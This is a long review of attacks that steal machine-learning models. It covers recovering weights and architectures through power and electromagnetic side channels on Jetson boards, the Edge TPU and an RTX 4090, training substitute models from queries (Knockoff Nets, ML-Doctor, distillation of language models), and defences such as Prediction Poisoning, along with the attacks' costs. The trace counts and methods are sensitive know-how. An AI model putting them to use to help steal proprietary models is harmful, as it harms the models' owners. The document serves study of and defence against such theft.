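They removed each computer's heat sink, cooled it with a fan and placed a probe near the capacitors beside the chip. They then studied the compiled code to find the order in which the GPU adds up its products. To learn where to look for a weight on the target, they changed that weight alone at random on a practice device and watched which part of the trace changed.

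The Jetson Nano stored weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. The team searched only between −5 and 5, where most trained weights lie, which left about 35,000 candidates for each weight. They report recovering 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of a version of EfficientNet, an image classifier with millions of parameters. Recovering some weights required up to 20 million traces. Collecting the traces took 10 days, and aligning them took another day or two.

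On the Jetson Orin Nano, where the weights were 8-bit integers, the attack recovered 316 parameters from the first layer. Each weight took 300,000 traces on average, though some needed up to 3 million, and collecting the traces took one day. The team could not continue to the second layer because the chip multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds the results in a single step. The attacker therefore has to guess all four weights together, which raises the number of candidates from 256 to 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

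The attacker can avoid this by setting three of the four inputs to zero, but that is difficult in deeper layers, where they control the inputs only indirectly. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes a similar limit in an earlier attack on a reconfigurable chip. That attack recovered weights from two layers, but only for filters with one input and one output channel.

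### What millions of weights would take

Horváth, Lauret and colleagues calculate that the cost of both recording and analysing the traces grows in proportion to the number of weights. *BarraCUDA* gives an analysis time of six minutes for each 16-bit weight, once the traces are aligned. At that rate, analysing one weight after another would take:

| Number of weights | Example | Time at six minutes per weight |
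|---|---|---|
| 9,564 | The two layers in *BarraCUDA* | 40 days |
| 550,000 | The eight-layer network that Qaiss and colleagues tested | 6 years |
| 11 million | ResNet-18 | 125 years |

Attackers can divide the work among many machines, and 1,000 machines would take about 46 days to extract ResNet-18. *BarraCUDA* therefore describes a complete extraction as beyond the team's means but possible for a well-funded company or government.

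That estimate assumes, as the team expected, that weights in deep layers take the same number of traces to recover as those near the start. Three team members, Horvath, Batina and Yarom, later tested this with Qaiss and colleagues, and the results contradicted it.

### Testing whole networks

Qaiss and colleagues used trained networks in their main noise-free simulations, whereas the *BarraCUDA* experiment used random weights. They also made the attacker rely on its own earlier guesses, so mistakes carried over into later guesses.

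Even without noise, deeper layers needed more traces. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for an approximate copy of the second layer, but the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. This happens because a trained network gradually discards unneeded detail from layer to layer, so many values in its deeper layers are the same for most images, often zero. If an input is always zero, the product is zero whatever the weight, so the measurements contain no information about that weight.

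The attacker can do better with realistic photos than with random inputs, because photos produce more varied values in the deeper layers. They can also choose where in the image to observe each filter. An attack on VGG-11 that always used the same position failed with 40,000 traces. When the attacker chose the position with the most varied inputs for each weight, the copy matched the original's accuracy of 92.78%.

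Rounding also makes the weights harder to recover. The gaps between the numbers that a 16-bit floating-point format can represent widen as the numbers get larger. Between 8 and 16, the gap is 0.0078125. If the running total is 8, adding either 0.010 or 0.011 gives 8.0078125, so the attacker cannot tell which product the chip added. Late in a long sum, a correct weight and its closest neighbour gave the same total for nearly all inputs. Even 150,000 noise-free traces were not enough to recover every weight of the eight-layer network exactly, whereas fewer than ten can reveal an AES encryption key.

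But rounding also removes errors. When the team changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, the running total usually returned to its correct value within a few additions. ReLU also removes some errors, because it turns any negative number into zero, correct or not. Small errors therefore tend to disappear instead of growing as they do in the review's model. This is why the attacker's copy of the eight-layer network worked even though many of its weights were slightly wrong. Images altered using that copy fooled the original about as often as images made using an exact one.

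Noise makes the attack much harder. With a small amount of noise, the eight-layer network needed about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. With four times as much noise, even 800,000 traces were not enough. To estimate how noisy a real measurement is, the team increased the noise until their simulation gave results similar to those of *BarraCUDA*. This took more than 50 times the noise level at which 800,000 traces had failed.

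At that level, with 12.24 million traces, the simulated attack recovered 86% of first-layer weights and 76% of second-layer weights in a network with random weights. As in *BarraCUDA*, the team gave the attacker the true values of all earlier weights and inputs. When they tried a trained EfficientNet and made the attacker use its own guesses instead, the attack recovered only 33.9% of first-layer weights and 1.7% of second-layer weights.

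These percentages count only exact matches, so some of the other weights may have been close. The collapse in the second layer still suggests the attack would fail there. Rounding can absorb tiny errors, but probably not the much larger ones that noise causes. The *BarraCUDA* result therefore shows that a GPU leaks information about individual weights, but it is much weaker evidence that an attacker could steal a whole network.

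A partial extraction can still help an attacker. In noise-free tests, the team kept the layers that the attack had recovered and retrained the rest. When they had recovered more layers, they needed less training data to match the original model, and the copy was better for making images that fooled the original. Attackers can tell where to stop because the best guess no longer stands out from the others once the extraction starts to fail.

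### Newer attacks on weights

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacks Tensor Cores, the parts of newer Nvidia GPUs built to multiply tables of numbers. Earlier attacks predicted the power use of one thread, a single stream of calculations. *Kraken* adds up the predictions for all the threads in a group that use the same weight at the same time, and this total matches the measurements more closely. It can also combine measurements from different moments, because a network uses the same weight many times.

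On a Jetson Orin Nano, the attack in *Kraken* recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. It needed roughly 100,000 to 300,000 traces on average, and combining three measurements reduced this to just over 10,000 for one weight. *Kraken* contrasts this with the millions of traces in *BarraCUDA*, but *BarraCUDA* had already averaged 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of computer. The improvement in comparable cases is therefore smaller than it sounds, although *Kraken*'s target was harder. The attack also relied on setting three of every four inputs to zero. The two papers share four authors, so *Kraken* does not independently confirm the earlier result.

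The team also measured an Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, from a metre away through glass while it ran the language model Llama 3.2 1B. They collected 2 million traces and tried to recover three individual weights, assuming they already knew the seven weights before each one. Out of 5,106 candidates, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. The team say the attack is not yet practical.

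*Kraken* points out that a thief may not need to recover every weight. Developers often adapt a public language model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The thief can download the public model and would only have to recover the additional weights. This could greatly reduce the number of weights to recover, but *Kraken* does not demonstrate such an extraction.

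| Experiment | Target | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano, 16-bit weights | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit weights | Up to 3 million | 316 parameters from one layer |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit weights | About 100,000 to 300,000 on average | All 288 weights in one layer |
| *Kraken* | RTX 4090, from one metre | 2 million | One of three weights ranked first |
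| Qaiss and colleagues | Simulated VGG-11, no noise | 20,000 | A copy as accurate as the original |
| Qaiss and colleagues | Simulated EfficientNet, realistic noise | 12.24 million | 33.9% of first-layer weights, 1.7% of second-layer weights |

*Guess My Weight* (2026) presents an attack that builds a profile of a chip's power use in advance, then uses it to recover a single 32-bit weight. *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2024) combines physical measurements with queries. The measurements help the attacker split a complex network into parts and apply mathematical methods that previously worked only on simpler networks. The attacker therefore doesn't have to read each weight from its effect on power use.

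### Architecture from Google's Edge TPU

Researchers have made more progress on extracting architectures. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian and colleagues attacked the Edge TPU, which runs only 8-bit models. They did not know the chip's internal design, but could run their own models on it.

The method rebuilds the network one layer at a time, starting with the first. The attacker records a trace of the target, then runs every plausible version of the first layer on the same type of chip and keeps the one whose trace matches best. With that layer fixed, the attacker does the same for the second, and so on. Each layer has 5,528 possible versions, which differ in type, size and other settings. Preparing examples of every two-layer combination in advance would instead require about 30 million, and each further layer would multiply that number again.

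The team tested the method on networks including MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50, and reported 99.91% accuracy. Because the attacker creates the examples during the attack, the method can also identify networks that nobody has studied before. It therefore depends much less on familiar designs, a dependence that Horváth, Lauret and colleagues criticised.

Networks with branches are harder to reconstruct because, when a layer combines the outputs of two earlier layers, the trace shows that the layer exists but may not show where both inputs came from. The attack does not recover weights. The team's university, NC State, says the team reported the vulnerability to Google.

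Some attacks that identify a model's architecture also work from further away. Nanowerk (2026) reports that a paper on doing this at long range, using a GPU's electromagnetic radiation, won an award at NDSS, a leading security conference.

### How phones might differ

None of these experiments used a phone or a model from a real app. *TPUXtract* comes closest because it targeted the Edge TPU, which Google also uses in its Pixel devices, but it tested a development board with the fan and heat sink removed.

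The results for weights may not carry over directly to phones either. Qaiss and colleagues studied 16-bit floating-point numbers, while many phone models use 8-bit integers. Integers would avoid the rounding problem and leave fewer values to try for each weight. But a chip that combines several weights in one step, as the Jetson Orin Nano does, makes each guess much harder. Qaiss and colleagues leave integer models to future work, so it is unclear whether weights would be easier or harder to steal from a phone.

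## Training a substitute model from queries

An attacker who can only use an app can still copy its model's behavior by training a substitute on the model's outputs.

In laboratory tests, substitutes trained this way can agree with the original on more than 90% of test images. Those tests mostly use small, simple images, and the best results come when the attacker's data closely resembles the owner's. Nayan and colleagues tried one query attack on models from real apps, and it stopped at the file-loading step.

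### The loop

*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) breaks the attack into three steps. The attacker chooses some inputs, sends them to the target and records its answers, then adjusts the substitute to bring its answers closer to the target's. A simple attack does this once, with inputs picked at random. Other attacks repeat the steps, using the partly trained substitute to choose the next inputs, such as ones that are difficult for it.

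The form of the answers also matters. A label names only the most likely class. Many models also give a probability for every class, so a photo of a face might be 70% happy, 20% surprised and 10% calm. The attacker can train the substitute to match the whole list by minimising

−Σₓ Σ꜀ f꜀(x) log g꜀(x)

where f꜀(x) is the probability that the target gives to class c for input x, and g꜀(x) is the substitute's. For each input, this sum is smallest when the two lists are the same. If the target reveals only a label, f꜀(x) is 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and the attacker never learns that the face looked slightly surprised.

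An app may show its user only the label, but attackers who can call the model's functions inside the running app, as Ren and colleagues did, may also be able to read the probabilities.

### When accuracy and fidelity diverge

A substitute model's accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct, and its fidelity is the share that match the target's. A substitute can therefore lose fidelity by being more accurate than the target. Suppose the target classifies 8 of 10 images correctly. A substitute that copies all ten answers, including the two mistakes, has 80% accuracy and 100% fidelity. One that gets all ten right has 100% accuracy but only 80% fidelity.

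This happens in practice too. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied an image classifier that was right 93.61% of the time. One of their substitutes reached an accuracy of 96.67%, so it was better than the original, but its fidelity was 93.50%. Their percentages imply the following counts for the 10,000 test images:

| | Images |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 9,215 |
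| Only the substitute right | 452 |
| Only the target right | 146 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 135 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 52 |

The substitute did better because it started with weights from a model trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photos, while the target started with random weights. Some of the thief's success therefore came from public data. To tell how much came from the target, we would need to compare the substitute's accuracy with that of the best model the same thief could have built without the target.

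### Knockoff Nets

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) studies an attacker who can only send images to a model, such as one that identifies bird species, and read the probabilities it returns. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or training data, or even what its classes mean.

The attacker sends the target model images from a large, unrelated collection and trains a substitute, called a "knockoff", on the target's outputs. If the target classifies bird species, most of the images may not contain a bird. The target still has to divide its probabilities among the species, and how it divides them reveals something about which shapes and colours it associates with each one.

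Orekondy and colleagues found that an attacker could train a copy that performed well by querying the target model with random images from a different source than the target's training data. This worked even when the copy's architecture differed from the target's. Letting the attacker learn which images were most informative reduced the number of queries needed in some settings. They report making a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service for as little as $30.

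Nayan and colleagues list the attack as reproduced. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) had already re-tested it and confirmed that it worked against complex models, but found that its success depended on certain conditions. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a knockoff with a different architecture from the target performed well provided that both models started from pre-trained weights.

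The attack also depends heavily on the attacker seeing the target's probabilities. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists the re-test's results for a target with 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 100,000 queries, the knockoff's accuracy was 88.2% when the attacker could see all the probabilities and 53.6% when they saw only labels. A model in an app that shows only the label is therefore much harder to copy this way, unless the attacker can get the probabilities by other means.

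Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a standard attack. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of two test attacks.

### ML-Doctor

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) present *ML-Doctor*, a tool that lets owners test their models against four kinds of attack, including model stealing. They assume a much better-informed attacker, who knows the target's architecture and uses the same one for the substitute. The attacker also has either 70% of the target's training images or other images from the same collection.

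The team trained 20 target models, using five architectures and four sets of images resized to 32 by 32 pixels. The results depended strongly on the images. With ResNet18, fidelity was 92.7% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, but only 52.4% on STL10, a set of colour photos of varied subjects such as cats and ships.

Liu and colleagues explain that attackers have more trouble finding suitable data for a complex task. They also found that models that had memorised their training images were harder to steal. But the STL10 target classified every training image correctly and only 52.4% of new ones, so few attackers would want it. The substitute's low fidelity is therefore weak evidence that a good model for a difficult task would be hard to copy.

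The target's training images were less useful to the attacker than new images from the same collection. Liu and colleagues suggest that the target is so confident about its training images that its probabilities reveal little beyond the label.

### The attempt on models from apps

Nayan and colleagues chose ML-Doctor to test query attacks on real models. It accepts models in PyTorch's .pt format, but only 8 of their roughly 3,000 unique app models were in that format, and none of the 8 loaded. They then repeated the original paper's experiment and got results of 92% to 94%, which they describe as consistent with that paper.

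That range matches the original result for Fashion-MNIST but is far above the one for STL10. The new run therefore probably covered only the easier images, though the review doesn't name the images used. The review calls the figures "accuracy", but they may be fidelity, because none of the original targets was more than 91.6% accurate.

Converting the files might not have been enough to fix this software failure. ML-Doctor requires the target's training data as well as the model, and someone who unpacked an app would not have that data, though the model's owner would. Researchers could use similar public data instead, but they would have to find some for each model and work out what the model's classes mean.

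The test would also have been a little unrealistic as a simulation of theft, since anyone who can load the model file already has the model. A more realistic test would send queries through the app, as Ren and colleagues did with their smile detector. Their experiment is better evidence about real apps than the ML-Doctor test, but it covers a single model and measures how well the substitute helps an attacker fool the original, not how well the substitute does the original's job.

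Nayan and colleagues doubt that query attacks are practical on small devices. They argue that even 10,000 queries would noticeably increase power use, and that defenders could detect and stop the attack. As with side-channel attacks, these objections matter much less when attackers use their own phones, which they can leave plugged in overnight.

### Two defences against Knockoff Nets

The review also tested two defences, Prediction Poisoning and Adaptive Misinformation, by running Knockoff Nets against models that used them.

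Prediction Poisoning changes the target's probabilities to mislead the substitute's training. For example, the target might classify a photo as 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% car. The defence could change this to 55% cat, 5% dog and 40% car. The top answer is still right, but a substitute trained on such answers learns that cats resemble cars. The defence chooses the changes that would push the substitute's weights as far as possible from the direction in which the original probabilities would have moved them.

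Adaptive Misinformation, which misleads only on unfamiliar inputs, is well suited to stopping Knockoff Nets because that attack relies on unrelated images.

| | Prediction Poisoning | Adaptive Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier result, as the review summarises it | Substitute's accuracy falls by up to 65% | Substitute's accuracy falls to 14.3% |
| Result when run again | Lower substitute accuracy of the two | Less computation of the two |
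| Loss of accuracy for the owner when run again | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Nayan and colleagues used standard models and image sets supplied with the defences. They don't report the substitutes' accuracy in their own runs, so readers can't tell how large the effect was. When they tried models from real apps, the code required a log file they didn't have, so, as with ML-Doctor, they learned nothing about how the method works on those models.

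Both defences have weaknesses that better software would not fix. Attackers can get around Adaptive Misinformation by using inputs that resemble the owner's data, such as ordinary bird photos for a bird classifier, and an honest user with an unusual photo may get a wrong answer. Prediction Poisoning mainly alters the probabilities, so it protects less against an attacker who needs only labels.

Changing the labels themselves would harm honest users, so an owner can change only a few. *Attackers Can Do Better* tested two other defences, set to change only about 1% of the labels. In most cases, the substitute's performance fell by no more than one percentage point.

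Running the defence on a phone creates a further problem because the phone belongs to the attacker. If the app computes the model's original answer before altering it, an attacker who controls the app may be able to read the original. Running the model and the defence together in a trusted execution environment (TEE) would make this harder.

### Why published results are hard to compare

Two papers may both report 85% fidelity for attacks of very different difficulty. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and trace this to differences in the datasets, the attacker's knowledge, the number of queries and the measures of success.

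Researchers trained the targets in those 47 papers on more than 20 datasets, but 45 of the papers include CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Attacks usually work better on the digits than on more complex images. One attack that sends the target random noise works on digit classifiers but fails on CIFAR-10. None of the seven most common target architectures was designed for phones.

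The attacker's knowledge varies in three ways. The attacker's images may come from the same source as the owner's, show the same kinds of things, be unrelated or be artificial. The target may reveal labels, probabilities or explanations of its answers. The substitute may or may not have the target's architecture. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that attacks can be compared fairly only within one combination, but the most popular combination has at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the combinations have none.

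Papers also leave out details that could change the result. Pre-trained weights can improve a substitute model considerably, but 29 of the 47 papers don't explicitly state which weights the substitute started from.

Query budgets range from fewer than 100 to many millions. The largest are mostly for attacks that use artificial images, because attackers who use real photos are limited by how many they have. Raw counts can mislead, since 50,000 queries are a lot for copying a digit classifier but may be few for a complex model.

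No measure of success appears in all 47 papers. Accuracy is the most common, but it means little unless the paper also gives the target's accuracy. Some papers report transferability, the share of images altered to fool the substitute that also fool the target. Larger changes to the images make the target easier to fool, and the maximum allowed change ranges from 0.01 in one paper to 0.9 in another.

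Oliynyk and colleagues recommend testing attacks on real services, but they acknowledge why researchers hesitate. Even a copy made for research could make a company lose its trade-secret protection, and researchers can't measure everything on a service whose model and training data they don't know.

### Which factors matter most

*Attackers Can Do Better* avoids many of these problems by varying one factor at a time. The team trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked each in 180 ways, seeing only the labels it returned. The attacks combined three substitute architectures, three sources of images, four ways of choosing the images and five budgets of 1,000 to 45,000 queries.

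The source of the images made a large difference to fidelity. The table shows the fidelity of one type of substitute, ResNet-18, to a ResNet-34 target trained from scratch, when queries were chosen at random. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but more varied images. The artificial images came from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator.

| Queries | Target's own kind of data (CIFAR-10) | Similar photos (CINIC-10) | Artificial images |
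|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 10,000 | 91.0% | 84.7% | 73.4% |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

An attacker with 1,000 images of the right kind did better than one with 45,000 artificial images. The artificial images still produced a partly successful copy, with far fewer queries than the millions that most earlier attacks of this type used. The attacker needs to know the target's classes to generate pictures of them, whereas the Knockoff Nets attacker doesn't need to know the classes.

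Attackers who use artificial images may also overestimate their success. The 45,000-query substitute had a fidelity of 92.9% when tested on more artificial images, but only 77.3% on real ones. Tests with CINIC-10 underestimated fidelity instead, because its images are harder than the target's own.

More accurate targets were easier to copy because substitutes learned the target's correct answers far better than its mistakes. For a target with 96.67% accuracy, the substitute matched 98.4% of the correct answers but only 21.1% of the wrong ones. The team concluded that the target's accuracy limits the substitute's fidelity. This is a tendency rather than a strict limit, because one of their substitutes had 91.95% fidelity to a target with 91.76% accuracy. Improving a model may still make it easier to steal.

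Matching the target's architecture did not always produce a better copy. With 1,000 queries, a smaller ResNet-18 copied the ResNet-34 target with 82.5% fidelity, compared with 78.7% for another ResNet-34. By 45,000 queries, the two were almost equal. The team recommend choosing an architecture that suits the amount and complexity of the attacker's data. If this holds for apps, learning the architecture through a side channel may not help a query attack much.

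Pre-training also affected fidelity. A small substitute trained from scratch on artificial images reached 68.3% fidelity against the ResNet-34 also trained from scratch, but only 51.0% against the pre-trained one.

All of these results come from one task, sorting tiny pictures into ten classes, so they are better evidence about which factors matter than about how well an attack would work on a particular app.

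### Tests on commercial services

Query attacks have had more success on real cloud services than on models from apps. Liang and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ that recognised emotions in faces, and services from Amazon and Microsoft that classified texts as positive or negative. They also studied older records of Google's emotion service.

With about 12,000 photos from one collection, the substitutes' fidelity was 64% against Amazon and 84% against Microsoft. The Microsoft result is similar to what other researchers had achieved on laboratory models. Amazon used eight emotions while the others used seven, which may explain part of the difference. The team didn't know what data the companies had trained on, or how they processed photos and answers.

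A substitute that scored well on one set of photos didn't always work on others. One substitute was trained on Amazon's answers to photos of people deliberately making exaggerated expressions. It agreed with Amazon on 78% of similar photos, but on only 34% of photos from a more natural collection. An attacker who wants a working product therefore needs photos like those its users will take.

The team also compared records of the services' answers from 2020 to 2022. The largest change was at Microsoft, where fidelity on one set of photos rose by 5.9 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. The service's own accuracy on those photos rose by 3 points over the same period, which fits the later finding that more accurate models are easier to copy. Fidelity against Amazon's text service fell by 2.4 points. Most other results barely changed, and the team found no clear sign that any company had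 added defences against copying. The records contained only the top answer's probability, so the team assumed that all the other answers were equally likely.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion service. They are still useful as a test of whether laboratory findings hold on real products, and several held only partly or not at all:

| Earlier finding | Result on the commercial services |
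|---|---|
| The right architecture helps a lot | Little difference between most modern architectures |
| Adding unlabelled images saves many queries | About 1 point more fidelity against Microsoft, about 6 against Amazon |
| Choosing the most informative images saves many queries | Never more than about 1 point better, and often worse |
| Images altered to confuse the substitute make better queries | Helped in some cases, but cut fidelity from 68% to 48% in one test on Face++ |
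| Less precise probabilities prevent copying | About 2 points less fidelity against Amazon, mixed results against Face++ |

The team didn't know which architectures the companies used, so they could test whether the choice of substitute architecture mattered, but not whether matching the target's architecture would have helped.

The result for choosing informative images seems to conflict with *Attackers Can Do Better*, where the same general approach raised fidelity by about 5 points at 10,000 queries. This may be because that test used artificial images, many of which may have been too similar to teach the substitute much, so choosing carefully could help more. Both teams found the approach unreliable with few queries, when the substitute is still too poor to identify useful images.

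The simple version of the attack, with random photos and ordinary training, worked about as well as the more elaborate ones. This is the most relevant finding for app developers because it means a thief wouldn't need much expertise to try the attack on a phone. But the cloud services accepted photos directly and returned detailed probabilities, while an app may take its input only from the camera and show a single word as the result.

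### Large-scale querying of language models

Query attacks on language models work on the same principle. The attacker collects the target's written answers and trains another model on them, a practice called distillation. In February 2026, Google reported a campaign that had sent more than 100,000 prompts to its commercial language models, which suggests that someone considers the method worth using at scale outside the laboratory. The number of prompts isn't a measure of how good the resulting copy was. It also isn't comparable with the query counts for image classifiers, because a written answer contains far more information than a label.

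The report concerns models on a company's servers, so it is not evidence that anyone has copied an on-device model this way. Google could detect the campaign because the prompts passed through its own systems. The developer of an offline app can't see users' prompts, so we can infer little about how often this happens on phones from a lack of similar reports. A thief may also find it easier to copy a language model's file directly from the phone, and would need to query the model only if the file is well protected.

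## What the attacks cost in computation, energy and labour

Training a substitute model can take a few minutes on one graphics card, and 10,000 queries to a mid-range image model use 2% to 3% of a phone's battery. Nayan and colleagues argue that extraction attacks can need a lot of computing and energy, and they give this as one reason to doubt that the attacks are practical, but their formulas and table of energy measurements don't show that the requirements are high. Human work was a far greater burden for the review team than computing or energy, and AI agents have begun to reduce some of it.

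### What the complexity formulas measure

Computer scientists use "big O" notation to describe how fast a method's work grows as its input gets larger. O(n), for example, means that doubling the input roughly doubles the work. The notation leaves out constant factors, so a method that takes a microsecond per item and one that takes an hour per item are both O(n).

| Attack | Formula | Meaning of the symbols |
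|---|---|---|
| DeepSniffer | O(k + f(n) + b·n) | k: types of kernel; n: length of the recorded sequence; f(n): work done by the sequence predictor; b: number of candidate answers the search keeps |
| DeepSteal | O(RowHammerAttacks) + O(W + T·B) | W: leaked bits; T·B: training iterations and batches |
| ML-Doctor | O(m·d·e) | m: queries; d: weights and biases in the network; e: epochs, or passes through the training data |

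DeepSniffer's formula covers only the last stage of the attack, in which a trained predictor turns a recorded sequence into a list of layers. The predictor reads the sequence step by step, so the computation should grow roughly in proportion to the sequence's length. The formula leaves out the work of recording the sequence and of training the predictor on thousands of generated networks.

The formula for DeepSteal includes the slowest step, the hammering, as a term called "RowHammerAttacks", but doesn't give its size. In the original ResNet-18 experiment, the hammering took more than ten days, so training the substitute afterwards adds little to the total time.

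ML-Doctor's formula is the clearest of the three, since doubling the number of queries, the size of the network or the number of epochs doubles the computation. But the formula requires the number of queries as an input, and an attacker doesn't know in advance how many are needed to make a good copy. Elsewhere in the review, Nayan and colleagues call the amount of computation the attack needs "undetermined" because few suitable datasets are public.

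Such formulas are a poor guide to how much computation a defence actually needs. Nayan and colleagues give Prediction Poisoning and Adaptive Misinformation the same formula, O(g·h), but Adaptive Misinformation needed less computation in their own tests.

### The cost of training one substitute

A worked example gives a better idea of the cost. Suppose an attacker has a target's answers to 10,000 photos and uses them to train a ResNet-18 substitute for 50 epochs. On a standard photo of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-18 does about 1.8 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition, which makes 3.6 billion operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much work again. Each photo therefore costs about 11 billion operations per epoch, and the total is

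10,000 × 50 × 1.1 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁵ operations

A graphics card that sustains 10 trillion operations a second would finish the computation in about nine minutes. At 300 watts, it would use 0.046 kilowatt-hours, which costs about one US cent at ordinary household prices.

The 50 epochs and the card's speed are assumptions, but even 200 epochs on a card a quarter as fast would take only about two and a half hours. The images in the original ML-Doctor experiments had 1/49 as many pixels, so training on them took far less computation.

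The formula omits most of the computation in this example. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so m·d·e comes to 5.5 × 10¹², a thousandth of the number of operations. This is mainly because the network uses most of its weights many times on each photo, at different positions in the image.

### The energy table

Nayan and colleagues measured two attacks and three defences. They left out ModelXRay because it doesn't need access to the victim's device, and DeepSteal and ShadowNet because they lacked the hardware.

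| Project | Network | Before (J) | After (J) | Difference (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSniffer | ResNet-18 | 0.45 | 29.98 | 29.53 |
| ML-Doctor | A simple image network | 0.70 | 33.81 | 33.11 |
| AES encryption | ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 3.28 | 2.87 |
| Prediction Poisoning | LeNet | 0.42 | 33.47 | 33.05 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | LeNet | 0.77 | 29.24 | 28.47 |

The paper reports an average consumption of around 30 joules, but the five "after" values average 26. Excluding AES, the average is 31.6, which may be the intended figure.

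Thirty joules is roughly 0.05% of the charge in a 4,000 mAh phone battery, which holds about 55,000 joules at 3.85 volts. However, the measurements come from a desktop computer, and there are good reasons to think they don't show the total energy of an attack.

According to the instructions that accompany the review, the computer had an Intel Core i7-8700 processor and an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. The team used Intel's Performance Counter Monitor (PCM), which reads the processor's built-in energy counters. Readers following the instructions take the difference between the "PPO energy" readings before and after an attack.

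"PPO" is almost certainly a misreading of "PP0", with a zero, short for "power plane 0". Roman Dementiev, who works on PCM, wrote on Intel's forum that PP0 covers "processor cores only". The table therefore leaves out the energy used by the A100, which does most of the arithmetic when a project trains a network on it. Even the figures for the cores are approximate, since Intel's counters give estimates on most chips, according to *Linux support for Power Measurement Interfaces*, a University of Maine web page.

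Nayan and colleagues also don't say how long each measurement lasted, so a reader can't tell whether 30 joules is the energy used by a whole attack or by one second of it. According to a reply in a forum thread titled *Intel PCM*, the program reports the joules used between readings. If readings are one second apart, the number of joules equals the power in watts.

The figures in the table look very much like one-second readings. *Reading RAPL energy measurements from Linux*, another University of Maine page, gives an example in which a processor's cores used 1.0 joule during one second of waiting. The "before" values, between 0.41 and 0.77 joules, are of the same order of magnitude. The "after" values fall between 29 and 34 joules for four quite different jobs, on networks ranging from the tiny LeNet to ResNet-18. Total energy would probably vary much more between these jobs, whereas a busy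 processor draws similar power whatever it is working on. AES may have a lower value because encrypting a file keeps the processor busy for only a fraction of a second.

If this reading is right, a whole attack uses far more than 30 joules. At 30 joules a second, even the quick test in the accompanying instructions, which runs each project for 20 seconds, would use 600 joules per project, not counting the GPU. In the ResNet-18 example, the GPU alone would use about 165,000 joules, or the energy in three full phone batteries.

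None of that energy has to come from the phone, though. A sensible attacker would train the substitute on their own computer and use the phone only to answer the queries.

### How much battery the queries use

Nayan and colleagues claim that 10,000 queries would noticeably increase a device's power use. They cite a 2016 paper, *Observability: A principled approach to provisioning sensors in buildings*, which, judging by its title, is unrelated to querying models on phones.

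*Smart at what cost?* (2021) provides better evidence. It reports measurements of models from popular Google Play apps running on three development boards with Qualcomm phone chips. One test simulated an hour-long video call in which a model separated the speaker from the background 15 times a second, or 54,000 times in total. Dividing the battery use by 5.4 therefore gives the battery use for 10,000 queries. Another test simulated a day's typing, with one run for each of 275 words.

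| Type of model | Battery use for 10,000 queries | Share of a 4,000 mAh battery |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, median | 1.1 to 1.4 mAh | 0.03% |
| Background separation, median | 84 to 115 mAh | 2% to 3% |
| Background separation, most demanding | 600 to 710 mAh | 15% to 18% |

The ranges cover the three boards. Models that separate a person from the background were among the heavier image models in the survey, so many others would use less. A model run took 35 to 76 milliseconds on average, depending on the board, so 10,000 queries would take between 6 and 13 minutes.

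A network as large as ResNet-18 would use much more energy. The boards performed a median of 730 to 873 million operations per joule. At 3.6 billion operations a query, 10,000 queries would take 42,000 to 50,000 joules, or 75% to 90% of a charge. This is a rough estimate, because large networks may run more or less efficiently than the median model. On one of the boards, a low-power signal processor used about a twentieth as much energy as the main processor on average, which would reduce the total to about 4% of a charge.

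Older software was even less efficient. *Characterizing the Deep Neural Networks Inference Performance of Mobile Applications* (2019) reports up to 8.11 milliwatt-hours for recognising one object on a phone. At that rate, 10,000 queries would drain more than five full batteries. Nayan and colleagues' claim is therefore true of some models, but too broad.

High battery use is a problem mainly for an attacker who runs the queries through malware on someone else's phone, and even that attacker could spread the queries out. At the median battery use for background separation, 10,000 queries over a month would use about 0.1% of the battery a day.

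Malware of this kind would make sense only if the victim's copy of the model differed from the one the attacker could install. *Smart at what cost?* reports a 2021 search of 16,653 apps that found no sign of models that kept training on the user's phone or of versions made for particular devices. If that is still true of most apps, attackers gain nothing by running the queries on a victim's phone.

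### Where the work went

The review team's trials ran into costs that don't appear in the formulas or the energy table. How much each one matters depends on how often an attacker has to pay it:

| Work or obstacle | Project in the review | How often an attacker faces it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the feature that makes the app load its model | ModelXtractor | For each app |
| Getting a local phone number or bank account | ModelXtractor | For each country or bank |
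| Retraining the predictor | DeepSniffer | For each type of device |
| Replacing obsolete or unavailable hardware | DeepSteal | Once |
| Adding support for another network design | DeepSteal | For each design |
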